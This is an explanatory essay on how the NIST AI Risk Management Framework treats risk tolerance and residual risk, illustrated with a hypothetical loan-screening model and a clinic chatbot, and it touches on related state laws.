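# Risk Tolerance and Residual Risk in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

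## What the framework is and the terms it uses for risk

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to identifying, measuring and handling the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement methods and technical standards, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. NIST asks organizations to decide how much risk they are ready to bear to achieve their objectives (risk tolerance) and to write down the risk that remains after they have dealt with it (residual risk). NIST does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable.

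In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. According to NIST's timeline (2021), the agency asked the public for information in July 2021, issued a concept paper that December and took comments on two drafts during 2022. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST says more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months.

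The *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the AI RMF as a voluntary framework for organizations of any size, in any sector, with any use for AI. NIST is not a regulator and cannot penalize a company for ignoring its advice. *Framing Risk* (2023) also concedes that using the framework will not by itself give an organization the right incentives. These require commitment at senior levels, and sometimes a change of culture across a whole industry.

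### One risk through the four functions

Most of the framework's practical content is in a list of outcomes that NIST calls the Core. *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups these outcomes under four functions, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a single numbered outcome. MAP 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." It describes a result but does not specify who determines the tolerances or how. NIST stresses that the Core is not a checklist. An organization may choose the subcategories that suit it and, once it has some governance in place, take the functions in any order.

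Suppose a bank is building a model to screen applications for small loans, and the model's training data include few self-employed people. The risk is that the model will reject self-employed applicants who would have repaid.

GOVERN concerns the bank as a whole, and NIST expects most users to put it in place first. Before anyone looks at the loan model, the bank should have procedures for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the bank's risk tolerance (GOVERN 1.3), and its executives should have taken responsibility for decisions about AI risk (GOVERN 2.3).

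Under MAP, the project team works out what could go wrong in this particular use. It records what the model is for and whom it affects (MAP 1.1), the monetary and non-monetary costs of errors (MAP 3.2), and the likelihood and size of each impact (MAP 5.1). To estimate likelihood and size, the team can draw on similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. It may notice at this stage that it has little data on the self-employed. NIST places an early go/no-go decision here, so the bank could drop the project before testing anything.

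MEASURE is the testing stage. The bank compares the model's errors for self-employed and salaried applicants (MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias) and brings in assessors who did not build the model (MEASURE 1.3). It also documents whatever it cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1), which matters here because a bank rarely finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is the only subcategory that explicitly compares remaining risk with risk tolerance. The bank would have to decide for itself whether unfair rejections count as a safety issue.

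Under MANAGE, the bank decides whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1), ranks the risk against its other risks (MANAGE 1.2), chooses a response (MANAGE 1.3) and documents the residual risk for the system's buyers and end users (MANAGE 1.4). After launch, it keeps monitoring the system, gives people a way to appeal (MANAGE 4.1) and makes someone responsible for switching the model off if it does not work as intended (MANAGE 2.4). If self-employed applicants repeatedly complained, the team would return to MAP.

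Two kinds of companion document add detail to the framework. The Playbook is an online collection of suggested actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. It is also voluntary, and NIST invites users to take what they need from it. A profile is a version of the framework adapted to one technology or setting. According to NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page, NIST released its Generative AI Profile on July 26, 2024, and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile on April 7, 2026.

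### Risk and its treatment

NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. It adapted the definition from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, and kept its view that consequences can be good as well as bad, but most of the framework deals with harm. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet, so the rejected borrower's loss is part of the risk even if the bank loses nothing.

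The framework gives no formula for combining likelihood and magnitude. Multiplying them can hide important differences between risks. Suppose the loan model is almost certain to cost 200 applicants $500 each, for a total of $100,000, and also carries a 1 percent chance of a data breach that would cost $10 million. The expected loss is about $100,000 in both cases, yet few boards would regard the two as the same problem. An organization that follows MAP 5.1 records likelihood and magnitude for each impact, which at least keeps the difference visible. The framework leaves the organization to decide how to weigh a rare disaster against frequent small harms.

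Once the bank knows its risks, it has to respond to them. MANAGE 1.3 lists four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. Its wording allows for others. The bank could mitigate the risk by collecting more data on self-employed borrowers or by sending their applications to a loan officer. It could transfer the risk by buying insurance, although that would cover the bank's losses and do nothing for the applicant. It could avoid the risk by dropping the model, or accept the risk and go ahead. An accepted risk in this sense is one that somebody decided to accept, with or without good reason. The term is easy to confuse with "acceptable risk", which means a risk there is good reason to accept.

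NIST uses its terms a little loosely here. It calls the four options risk responses, and in its introduction to MANAGE it uses "risk treatment" for plans to respond to, recover from and communicate about incidents. But NIST also adopts the ISO definition of residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, which makes little sense if treatment means only incident plans. It is better to read "treatment" as covering whatever an organization does about a risk.

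### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

People who work in risk management often speak of risk appetite as well as risk tolerance. NIST does not use the word "appetite" in the framework's chapter on framing risk or in the Core, but it does use it elsewhere. In October 2026 the agency published a draft revision of Special Publication 800-221, its guidance on bringing technology risks into enterprise risk management, the practice of looking at all of an organization's risks together. The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), lists risk appetite and risk tolerance as separate keywords.

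In enterprise risk management, appetite usually means the broad kinds and amounts of risk an organization's leaders are willing to take on. Tolerance is narrower and means how much risk, or how much departure from a target, the organization will accept in a given activity. The bank's board might state an appetite for moderate lending risk and very little appetite for treating customers unfairly. A tolerance for the loan model would be something a tester could check, such as a maximum gap between the error rates for self-employed and salaried applicants.

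The AI RMF uses "risk tolerance" for both a general appetite for risk and a specific limit on it. A bank could satisfy the wording of MAP 1.5 with either the board's general statement or the tester's limit, since each expresses a readiness to bear risk. For MEASURE 2.6, the bank has to show that remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, and only the limit is much use for that. An organization that records its appetite as its tolerance will have nothing definite to compare its test results with.

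The draft also treats risk from the enterprise's point of view. In *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST lists "super intelligence" beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains as a source of technology risk, and recommends describing such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. (NIST now writes "super intelligence" for AI because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to change the term, though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*.) In those terms, the harm to an unfairly rejected applicant could appear only as a small risk to the bank's reputation, whereas the AI RMF's definition counts that harm directly. Comments on the draft are open until December 7, 2026.

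### Version 1.0 and its revision

Version 1.0 is still the published text. NIST describes it as a living document and says on its website that a revised version is in progress. NIST does not appear to have released a revised draft as of early December 2026.

Part of the revision stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025. NIST describes one of its tasks under the plan as revising the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That description does not mention risk tolerance. The instruction most obviously affects GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Five subcategories mention risk tolerance (GOVERN 1.3, MAP 1.5, MAP 3.2, MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 2.6), and none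 of them refers to any of the three subjects. NIST could therefore carry out the instruction in full without changing the text on risk tolerance. It could also make broader changes, since it had always planned to update the framework as the technology and international standards developed.

### State laws that refer to the framework

Although the framework is voluntary, a few state legislatures have attached legal consequences to it. Texas is the clearest case in late 2026, though the effect there is smaller than summaries suggest. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds uncurable. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through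 an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized AI risk management framework.

Under the Texas statute, a company that complies with a non-binding framework has an affirmative defense only if it also found the violation itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes the statute more broadly, as offering compliance with such a framework as an affirmative defense. A company that finds a violation through its own testing or a user's complaint gets the same protection without following any framework, so NIST's profile is one of several routes to the defense. The Texas chapter does not set a level of acceptable risk, so a company that relies on NIST's guidance presumably still chooses its own.

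Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given the framework a larger role. It would have required companies using AI for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, to take reasonable care, and let them demonstrate it with a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) recounts. The law was due to start on June 30, 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14, after heavy pushback from industry and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

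The new law focuses on telling consumers when an automated system has influenced a decision about them and giving them a human review if the decision goes against them. It drops the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, required risk management programs and affirmative defenses (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. Following the AI RMF may still be good practice for a Colorado lender, but it no longer has the legal use the 2024 law would have given it.

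Montana has a narrower rule that names the framework. The Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of the AI RMF. This is a weaker duty than complying with the framework, and the policy is due only after the system is running. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California requires companies to publish how their approach to risk lines up with recognized national or international standards, and the AI RMF would fit that description.

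Texas law ties its defense to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile, and Montana law ties its rule to the latest version of the AI RMF itself. When NIST finishes revising the AI RMF, operators of critical infrastructure in Montana will have a different text to consider, even if the state legislature doesn't vote again.

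## Risk tolerance: what it means and who sets it

NIST says that organizations can use the AI RMF to rank their risks, but that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". This statement opens a three-paragraph passage (section 1.2.2 in NIST's PDF, 1.1.2 on its website) in which NIST also defines the term, lists what can influence a tolerance and tells organizations where to look for one.

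### A readiness to bear risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organization's or AI actor's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". It adapted the definition from ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary of risk management. Risk managers usually quote the guide's 2009 edition as defining tolerance as readiness to bear the risk "after risk treatment". If that quotation is accurate, NIST had dropped that phrase by its second draft of August 2022.

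Those words limit the bank's tolerance to residual risk. Without them, the bank could also compare its tolerance with the untreated risk. The difference probably matters most at the first go/no-go decision, when the team has not treated any risks yet and might drop a project it could have fixed. It matters less later, because under MEASURE 2.6 the bank compares its tolerance with residual risk anyway.

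NIST also changed "stakeholder" to "AI actor" between the second draft and version 1.0, so the definition now refers to the readiness of an organization or AI actor. In the NIST draft, AI actors are people and organizations with an active role in a system's life cycle, while affected people have a consultative role. A rejected applicant has a stake in the loan model but hardly an active role. The new wording makes it a little easier to read tolerance as the bank's readiness to bear risk, even where the applicant bears the loss.

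The first draft, from March 2022, was more concrete. NIST called the equivalent passage "Risk Thresholds" and defined a threshold as a value that triggers a response, action or escalation. In its comments, the consulting firm Avanade gave the example of a company that could count how many customers a day ask its customer service chatbot for a human, and launch a review if the number reaches 20. By August NIST had replaced thresholds with tolerance, which it defined as "readiness or appetite", and in version 1.0 it removed "appetite". The passage now describes an attitude to risk, which helps explain why a bank could record either a general statement or a testable limit as its tolerance.

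NIST says risk tolerance and the level of risk acceptable to organizations or society are "highly contextual" and depend on the application and use case. It expects tolerances to change over time and to differ between organizations with different priorities and resources. Two banks could buy the same loan model and both follow the framework while setting different limits on how much worse the model may treat self-employed applicants.

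System owners, industries, communities and policy makers can all influence risk tolerance through their policies and norms. NIST wrote in its March 2022 draft that thresholds "should be set through policies and norms" that regulators, communities and others could establish. Since August 2022, it has said only that policies and norms can influence tolerances.

### Existing rules first

NIST tells organizations to follow existing regulations and guidelines on risk criteria, tolerance and response. These can come from a sector, a discipline, a profession or the organization itself, so the bank's own lending policy would count. Where no guidelines exist, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance".

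The bank would probably need both steps. Federal law bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, but not self-employment. Unless the bank's own policy covers this, it has to decide how large a gap between self-employed and salaried applicants is reasonable.

NIST does not define "reasonable". *Map*, the Playbook page for the MAP function, suggests considering levels of risk from negligible to critical, and sources of risk: financial, operational, safety and wellbeing, business, reputational and model risks. Most of these are naturally read as risks to the organization. A bank that used the list as a template could easily leave out the rejected applicant's loss, or count it only as bad publicity. Elsewhere in the Playbook, *Manage* does tell organizations to prioritize negative impacts on individuals, groups and society, along with physical safety and legal liability.

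NIST also concedes that where organizations cannot yet resolve the difficulties of specifying a tolerance, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". Avanade objected to a similar sentence in the second draft because it seemed to imply that the framework might not help organizations without a tolerance. It suggested giving them simple guidance on setting a first tolerance and revising it over time. NIST kept the concession, and most of the guidance Avanade wanted is in the Playbook.

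The concession is reasonable, because some harms are hard to compare with benefits and a made-up limit could give false comfort. But NIST does not say in the passage whether an organization in such a context should hold the system back or go ahead without the framework. The nearest advice is in the Playbook, where NIST says an organization may consider a "no-go" decision if mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. That advice covers a bank that cannot work out what its risks are, but does not clearly cover one that knows its risks and cannot decide how much is too much.

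### Setting a tolerance and revising it

Under GOVERN 1.3, the bank uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management a system needs, but it only determines its tolerances under MAP 1.5, which most users would reach later. This order makes sense if the board first sets a general tolerance and the project team then works out a specific one for the loan model. NIST gives some support for this reading when it says that governing authorities can determine the policies that direct an organization's risk tolerance, while managers align the technical work with those policies.

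For GOVERN 1.3, NIST's *Govern* describes a typical scoring method. The bank estimates the impact and likelihood of a risk, multiplies them or combines them qualitatively, and places the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. It can then give more attention to the systems with the worst ratings. If the bank multiplies, it will need another way to tell a rare disaster from frequent small losses.

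NIST uses "tolerance" confusingly in the Playbook. On the GOVERN page, tolerances range from negligible to critical, with critical covering risks that can cause irredeemable losses. On the MANAGE page, systems with lower tolerances receive greater oversight. Taken literally, the two statements would give the least oversight to the most dangerous systems. The GOVERN scale makes more sense as a rating of how risky a system is, which an organization can then compare with how much risk it is prepared to bear.

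The Playbook's most useful advice on MAP 1.5 is to identify a maximum risk above which the organization will not deploy a system, or will retire it early. Suppose the bank tests its model on past loans and finds that it would have rejected 6 percent of the salaried borrowers who repaid and 13 percent of the self-employed borrowers who repaid, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the bank's maximum gap is 5 points, it cannot deploy the model until the team narrows the gap. If the maximum is 10 points, it can deploy the model as is. The Playbook gives no reason to choose 5 over 10, but it encourages the bank to set a number, or some other definite limit, before debating whether to launch.

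The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, writes in *Framing the Risk Management Framework* that the MAP function recommends that organizations decommission or stop deploying systems that exceed their maximum tolerance. That is a fair account of the Playbook, but MAP 1.5 itself only requires an organization to determine and document its tolerances.

NIST adds that go/no-go decisions can take stakeholder feedback into account but should remain independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. This is difficult when the bank has the most money at stake. Giving the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch would help, though NIST does not go into that much detail.

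The Playbook also asks organizations to record how they set their tolerances. The bank would note which regulations it followed, what criteria and assumptions it used, and how it arrived at its maximum. Under MANAGE 1.2, NIST suggests reviewing tolerances regularly and adjusting them based on monitoring. If complaints show that rejected applicants are turning to payday lenders, the bank might lower its maximum gap from 10 points to 5.

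Recalibration can also loosen a limit. A bank with a 5-point maximum and a 7-point gap could raise the maximum to 8 and keep using the system. Sometimes that would be justified, for instance if the bank learned that the harm was smaller than it had thought. NIST sets no rule against loosening a limit after a system has failed to meet it. A good record would at least show an auditor what had happened. Applicants might never find out, since NIST leaves public disclosure to each organization's policies. Its examples of what to disclose (impact assessments, audits, model documentation and test results) do not include tolerances.

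### The stop clause

NIST comes closest to setting a limit of its own in the framework's next passage, on prioritizing risks. It says that when an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its three examples are when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. This recommendation (the "stop clause") applies to development as well as deployment, so a company that withdrew a dangerous product but kept developing the model behind it would not be following it. Stopping "in a safe manner" matters because people may depend on the system. For example, a hospital might need a replacement in place before it switched off a faulty triage tool.

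The triggers require different kinds of evidence. An organization can observe severe harms that are already occurring, at least if it monitors its system and listens to complaints, but it has to forecast imminent impacts. The trigger for catastrophic risks is the hardest to apply because NIST gives no minimum probability. For example, a developer might estimate a one-in-a-million chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic. The developer should stop if any chance of catastrophe is enough to meet the trigger, but it might be able to continue if "catastrophic risks" means risks that are still enormous after allowing for their low probability. NIST's definition of risk, which combines probability and consequence, supports the second reading but doesn't settle the question.

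The loan model would probably not trigger the clause. Some rejected applicants would suffer, but a bank could reasonably conclude that missing out on a small loan is not a severe harm. A model that wrongly cut off people's disability payments would be a much clearer case of severe harm. Most everyday AI systems are more like the loan model, so how much risk is acceptable depends almost entirely on the organization's own tolerance.

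It is less clear whether the clause limits what an organization may tolerate. The better reading is that an organization following the framework should stop in the three cases whatever tolerance it has set, because NIST presents them as examples of unacceptable risk without mentioning the organization's tolerance. A company might argue that "unacceptable" just means "above our own tolerance", in which case a company with a very high tolerance would never have to stop, but the text does not fit that reading well. The organization still decides what counts as significant, severe or catastrophic, and when it has managed the risk sufficiently to resume. NIST does not require anybody outside the organization to check these decisions.

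The drafts show how the clause developed. It was not in the passage on thresholds in March 2022, where NIST made a more general point. When a system presents unacceptable risks, it wrote, the question is not how to manage them better but whether anyone should design, develop or deploy the system at all. The clause appeared in the second draft that August, in the passage on risk tolerance, and NIST revised it for version 1.0:

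| Part of the clause | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Link to the three cases | "where" | "such as where" |
| First case | "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" |
| Condition for resuming | risks can be "sufficiently mitigated" | risks can be "sufficiently managed" |

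Some of these changes improved the clause. Every organization has a highest risk, even if all its risks are small, so "unacceptable" is a better test. "Such as" allows for cases beyond the three. The last change is more worrying. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but an organization can also manage a risk by transferring or accepting it. A company could now claim to have managed a catastrophic risk by buying insurance, although critics could easily reply that this doesn't manage the risk "sufficiently".

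In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), submitted between the two versions, five researchers quoted the sentence and asked NIST to keep it. They accepted that the details of risk tolerance depend on context, but believed there was broad agreement that organizations should give the highest priority to cases like these three. They also pointed out that NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity risk assessment includes an impact scale with criteria for a "catastrophic adverse effect". An organization unsure what "catastrophic" means in the AI RMF could start there. The Berkeley researchers had also commented on the March draft, so they may have influenced the clause, but they did not say who proposed it when they asked NIST to keep it.

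### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST's Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from false statements to assistance with chemical and biological weapons. It lists seven suggested actions under GOVERN 1.3, and several are more specific than the Playbook's.

One action NIST suggests is to set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance as part of approving deployment. A company that sells a medical chatbot might require it to make fewer than a certain number of dangerous errors on a set of drug interaction questions. The company would choose the questions and the number. Another suggestion is that developers of highly capable models, before they start development, have a plan for periodically testing the model for dangerous capabilities related to weapons and cyberattacks, and a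 policy for responding to the results. NIST also suggests asking stakeholder communities which uses are unacceptable, which gives outsiders a say in some of the limits.

Two of the actions build on the stop clause. One is for organizations to reevaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable negative risk, and the other is to devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses it. The first is further evidence that "unacceptable" does not simply mean "above the organization's tolerance", because if it did, there would be little point in reevaluating the tolerance to account for it. The second is useful in practice because a company that has already decided who can stop a training run, and on what evidence, is more likely to stop one than a company that has to decide this during a crisis.

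NIST also changed the third trigger. The stop clause applies where "catastrophic risks are present", while the profile's wording applies where "large-scale risks could occur". The profile's wording is broader, since a risk can be large in scale without being catastrophic. It suits an instruction to reconsider a tolerance better than an instruction to stop work. But the plan to halt also concerns "unacceptable negative risk", so a developer could reasonably apply the broader wording to that plan too.

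The framework does not limit when an organization can accept a risk, but under MANAGE 1.3 in the profile, NIST tells organizations to "mitigate, transfer, or avoid" risks that surpass their tolerances. Acceptance is not on that list, so an organization that follows the profile cannot accept a risk above its own limit. For risks within tolerance, it should document the trade-offs and might release a model in stages. Under MANAGE 2.4, it should also set specific criteria for deactivating a system, in line with its risk tolerances and appetites.

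The profile's tables of actions contain no numerical limit on risk and list nothing under MAP 1.5 or MANAGE 1.4. Both subcategories still apply to generative AI developers, since NIST says the actions in the framework and the Playbook already apply to generative AI. The public working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. NIST says it may add missing subcategories later.

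The profile also has a gap in its coverage of catastrophic risks. NIST limited it to risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Models have become far more capable since then, and the profile offers developers of the most advanced ones little guidance on some of the risks for which the stop clause matters most.

### The planned critical infrastructure profile

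*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. It does not mention risk tolerance, thresholds or residual risk, although a definite limit might seem easier to set here because many of the systems already have safety requirements. It does mention some stringent requirements that the profile will address, including predictable behavior, explainability and the ability to fail safely. These are properties of a system's design, and a system can have them and still be too risky. For example, a controller that shuts down safely whenever it makes an error could cause an unacceptable number of blackouts if it makes errors every week.

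The note is a two-page plan, so the finished profile could go further. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to align with existing guidance and ask for standards and industry conventions it should take into account. If any of these contain numerical limits, NIST could include them without departing from its approach, because the AI RMF already tells organizations to follow sector rules first. The profile is also supposed to help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. A power company will find that easier if it can tell a supplier how many failures a year it will tolerate.

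## Residual risk: what is documented and for whom

A customer that knows how many failures it will tolerate also needs to know how many to expect. In the AI RMF, the expected number falls under residual risk, which NIST defines in two ways. In its passage on prioritizing risks, NIST uses the ISO Guide 73 definition, "risk remaining after risk treatment", while in MANAGE 1.4 it defines negative residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

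An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A vendor sells clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments. It handles 10,000 conversations a month at a typical clinic. From its first tests, the vendor estimates that 20 of those conversations will contain wrong medication advice, 5 will leak private information and 10 will end in a booking error. The vendor adds a filter that sends most medication questions to a nurse, and it restricts which records the chatbot can read. It accepts the booking errors because clinic staff can fix them by phone.

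| Problem | Monthly cases before treatment | Cases remaining after treatment | Cases the vendor did nothing to mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medication advice | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Privacy leaks | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Booking errors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 10 |

Under the ISO definition, 15 cases remain. On a literal reading of MANAGE 1.4, only the 10 booking errors count, because the vendor has mitigated the other two risks. That reading leaves out the cases most likely to hurt someone, and NIST probably didn't intend it. "Unmitigated risks" can also mean the part of each risk left after mitigation, which matches the ISO definition and gives 15 cases. However, a vendor could follow the literal wording in good faith.

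The literal wording, a sum of unmitigated risks, works better for transferred risks. If the vendor insured itself against privacy claims, it could count the risk as treated and report that little remained for itself. But the insurance mitigates nothing for a patient whose records leak, so the leak still counts as an unmitigated risk.

Neither definition deals well with risks that nobody has identified. Suppose the chatbot gives worse advice in Spanish and the vendor has only tested it in English. The extra risk remains after treatment, so the ISO definition covers it. "All unmitigated risks" covers it too, but the vendor cannot count a risk it doesn't know about. In the Playbook, NIST describes residual risks more narrowly, as documented risks that an organization has chosen to accept or transfer, which excludes the Spanish problem. Under MEASURE 3.1 the vendor should keep looking for unanticipated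 risks, and under MANAGE 2.3 it should have a procedure for responding when it finds one. A careful vendor would also list what it has not tested alongside its 15 known cases.

### Why the sum is hard to calculate

The total of 15 is a count of cases, so wrong medication advice adds no more to it than a booking error. NIST's definition of risk includes the size of the consequences, so adding up risks requires a common scale. The vendor might give a booking error 1 point, a privacy leak 20 and wrong medication advice 100. The residual risk would then be 430 points, with the leak contributing about 5 percent. If a privacy officer wanted a leak to be 200 points, the total would be 610 and the leak's share would be about a third.

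NIST supplies no weights for combining different harms. For MAP 5.1, it suggests that organizations set their own scales for measuring impact and apply them uniformly to all their AI systems. It mentions red-amber-green ratings, simulations and econometric methods. Harms can be added up if an econometric method puts them all in dollars, but not if they are rated by color, because the colors don't show how much worse one harm is than another.

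Even on a good scale, a total can hide what a clinic most needs to know. With the first set of weights, the vendor could halve the cases of wrong advice from 4 to 2, let booking errors rise from 10 to 210, and still report 430 points. Clinics would disagree strongly about whether that change was an improvement. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) makes a similar point about trade-offs between qualities such as privacy and accuracy. Analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. The sensible way to follow MANAGE 1.4 is therefore to document a list of risks, with a total only as an extra.

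### From the decision to proceed to the record

Under MANAGE 1.1, the vendor determines whether the chatbot achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. In the Playbook, NIST treats this as weighing risks against benefits, and suggests asking whether AI is the right solution. For example, an online booking form might do half of the chatbot's job without the medication risk.

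In the framework's numbering, the MANAGE 1.1 decision comes before the vendor has treated any risks or documented what remains. The order isn't binding, and the vendor should return to that decision once it knows about the 15 remaining cases, although MANAGE 1.4 contains no instruction to do so.

Under MANAGE 1.2, the vendor prioritizes risk treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources or methods. Residual risk therefore depends partly on the vendor's resources. A vendor with two engineers will leave more risk untreated than a vendor with twenty, even if both rank their risks correctly.

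MANAGE 1.3 calls for responses only to the risks an organization considers high priority. If the vendor ranks booking errors as low priority, it doesn't have to plan a response or record a decision to accept them, so they can become residual risk without anyone having made a decision. The word "all" in MANAGE 1.4 means these risks still belong in the record. Ten booking errors a month may not matter much, but a vendor can rank a risk wrongly, and the clinic is more likely to notice if the risk is listed.

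MANAGE 1.4 is also ambiguous about who the documentation is for. NIST asks organizations to document residual risks "to both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". Grammatically, the acquirers and end users are the people facing the risks, but the phrase could also describe the people who should receive the document. NIST gives some support to the second reading in its passage on prioritizing risks, which says that documenting residual risks will make the provider fully consider the risks of deployment and will inform end users about them.

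### Documenting, disclosing and accepting

One of the three actions the NIST Playbook suggests for MANAGE 1.4 is to document residual risks in the organization's risk response plans, marking those it has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. The booking errors clearly belong there. The wrong medication advice is less obvious, because the vendor cut it by 80 percent, which is more than minimal mitigation. But by releasing the chatbot with four expected cases a month, the vendor accepts those cases and should record them as accepted.

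NIST also suggests establishing procedures for disclosing residual risks to "relevant downstream AI actors". The remaining action is to inform those actors of requirements for safe operation, known limitations and suggested warning labels. The vendor might tell clinics that a nurse must be on duty whenever the chatbot is running, that it is unreliable on children's doses, and that the chat window should advise patients to check doses with a pharmacist. (NIST refers readers to MAP 3.4 for the warning labels, but the Playbook's advice on them is under MAP 3.5.)

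A vendor could document its risks without disclosing them. A risk response plan is usually an internal document, and MANAGE 1.4 does not clearly require the vendor to show it to anyone. The vendor could also disclose limitations without disclosing how much risk remains. The warning "The chatbot may make mistakes about medication" states a known limitation, but it applies to almost any chatbot, and a clinic can't compare it with its risk tolerance. The clinic would need something more specific, such as "4 wrong answers in 10,000 conversations, after filtering".

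A record of a risk doesn't show that someone with authority decided to accept it. For MANAGE 2.2, NIST also suggests documenting risk acceptance procedures, so an auditor could look beside the four cases for the name of the person who accepted the risk and their reason. That would show only that the vendor had accepted the risk, and NIST's framework has no equivalent of the European duty to judge residual risk acceptable. Disclosing the risk also doesn't mean that other people have accepted it. A clinic that sees the figures and buys the chatbot has arguably accepted the risk for itself, but the same is hardly true of a patient who scrolls past a warning.

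### Who should hear about the risk

NIST names different people in different places:

| Passage | Subject | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prioritization | Who bears residual risk | End users, or affected individuals and communities |
| Risk prioritization | Who learns about it from the documentation | End users |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Documenting residual risk | Downstream acquirers and end users |
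| Playbook on MANAGE 1.4 | Disclosure, limitations and warnings | Relevant downstream AI actors |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Communicating incidents and errors | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities |

The clinic is a downstream acquirer, and a patient who types a question is an end user. If a mother asks about her son's medicine, the boy is an affected individual who bears most of the risk but doesn't use the chatbot. NIST recognizes that residual risk directly affects people like him, yet it names only end users as the people the documentation will inform.

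Whether the boy counts as an AI actor depends on which part of the framework one reads. In the main text, NIST reserves the term for those with an active role in a system's life cycle, which leaves him out. But in *Appendix A*, NIST lists end users, affected individuals and the general public under "Additional AI actors", and notes that affected individuals do not necessarily interact with the system. Under that broader meaning, "relevant downstream AI actors" could include his family. The Playbook's examples suggest a narrower group, people engaged in procuring or using a system.

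Affected people have a mainly consultative role in the framework, so information flows mostly from them to the organization. Under MANAGE 4.3, the organization also tells affected communities about incidents and errors. If the chatbot recommends a harmful dose for the boy, his community should hear about it, but NIST never clearly recommends telling them beforehand that the vendor expects four such errors a month. The closest provision is GOVERN 4.2, under which teams communicate about impacts "more broadly", but it doesn't specify an audience.

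In practice the vendor probably doesn't know who the patients are and has to rely on the clinic to pass on warnings. A clinic that follows the framework would have its own reasons to warn them, because the patients are its end users as well.

### Comparing residual risk with tolerance

Under MEASURE 2.6, an organization should demonstrate that the system it is about to deploy is safe, that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, especially when operating outside the limits of its knowledge. For the chatbot, failing safely might mean handing an unfamiliar question to a nurse instead of guessing.

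Suppose one clinic tolerates up to 5 cases of wrong medication advice a month and another tolerates up to 3. The vendor's figure is 4. On this risk alone, the first clinic may deploy the chatbot and the second may not, unless the vendor improves it or the clinic limits it to booking appointments. Both clinics are following the framework. The first may have a good reason for its higher tolerance, such as patients who would otherwise get no advice at night, or it may just be less careful. It would pass the comparison in MEASURE 2.6 either way.

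NIST refers to "the risk tolerance" without saying whose. If the vendor tolerates 10 cases, its chatbot easily passes the vendor's own comparison, and a clinic told only that it passed learns very little. NIST warns in Appendix A that a supplier's tolerance may not match that of the organization deploying its technology, and notes in its discussion of third-party risk that their measurements may not match either. The vendor might count advice as wrong only if it could cause serious harm, while the clinic counts every dose that differs from the label, so the clinic needs to know the vendor's definition of wrong advice as well as its number.

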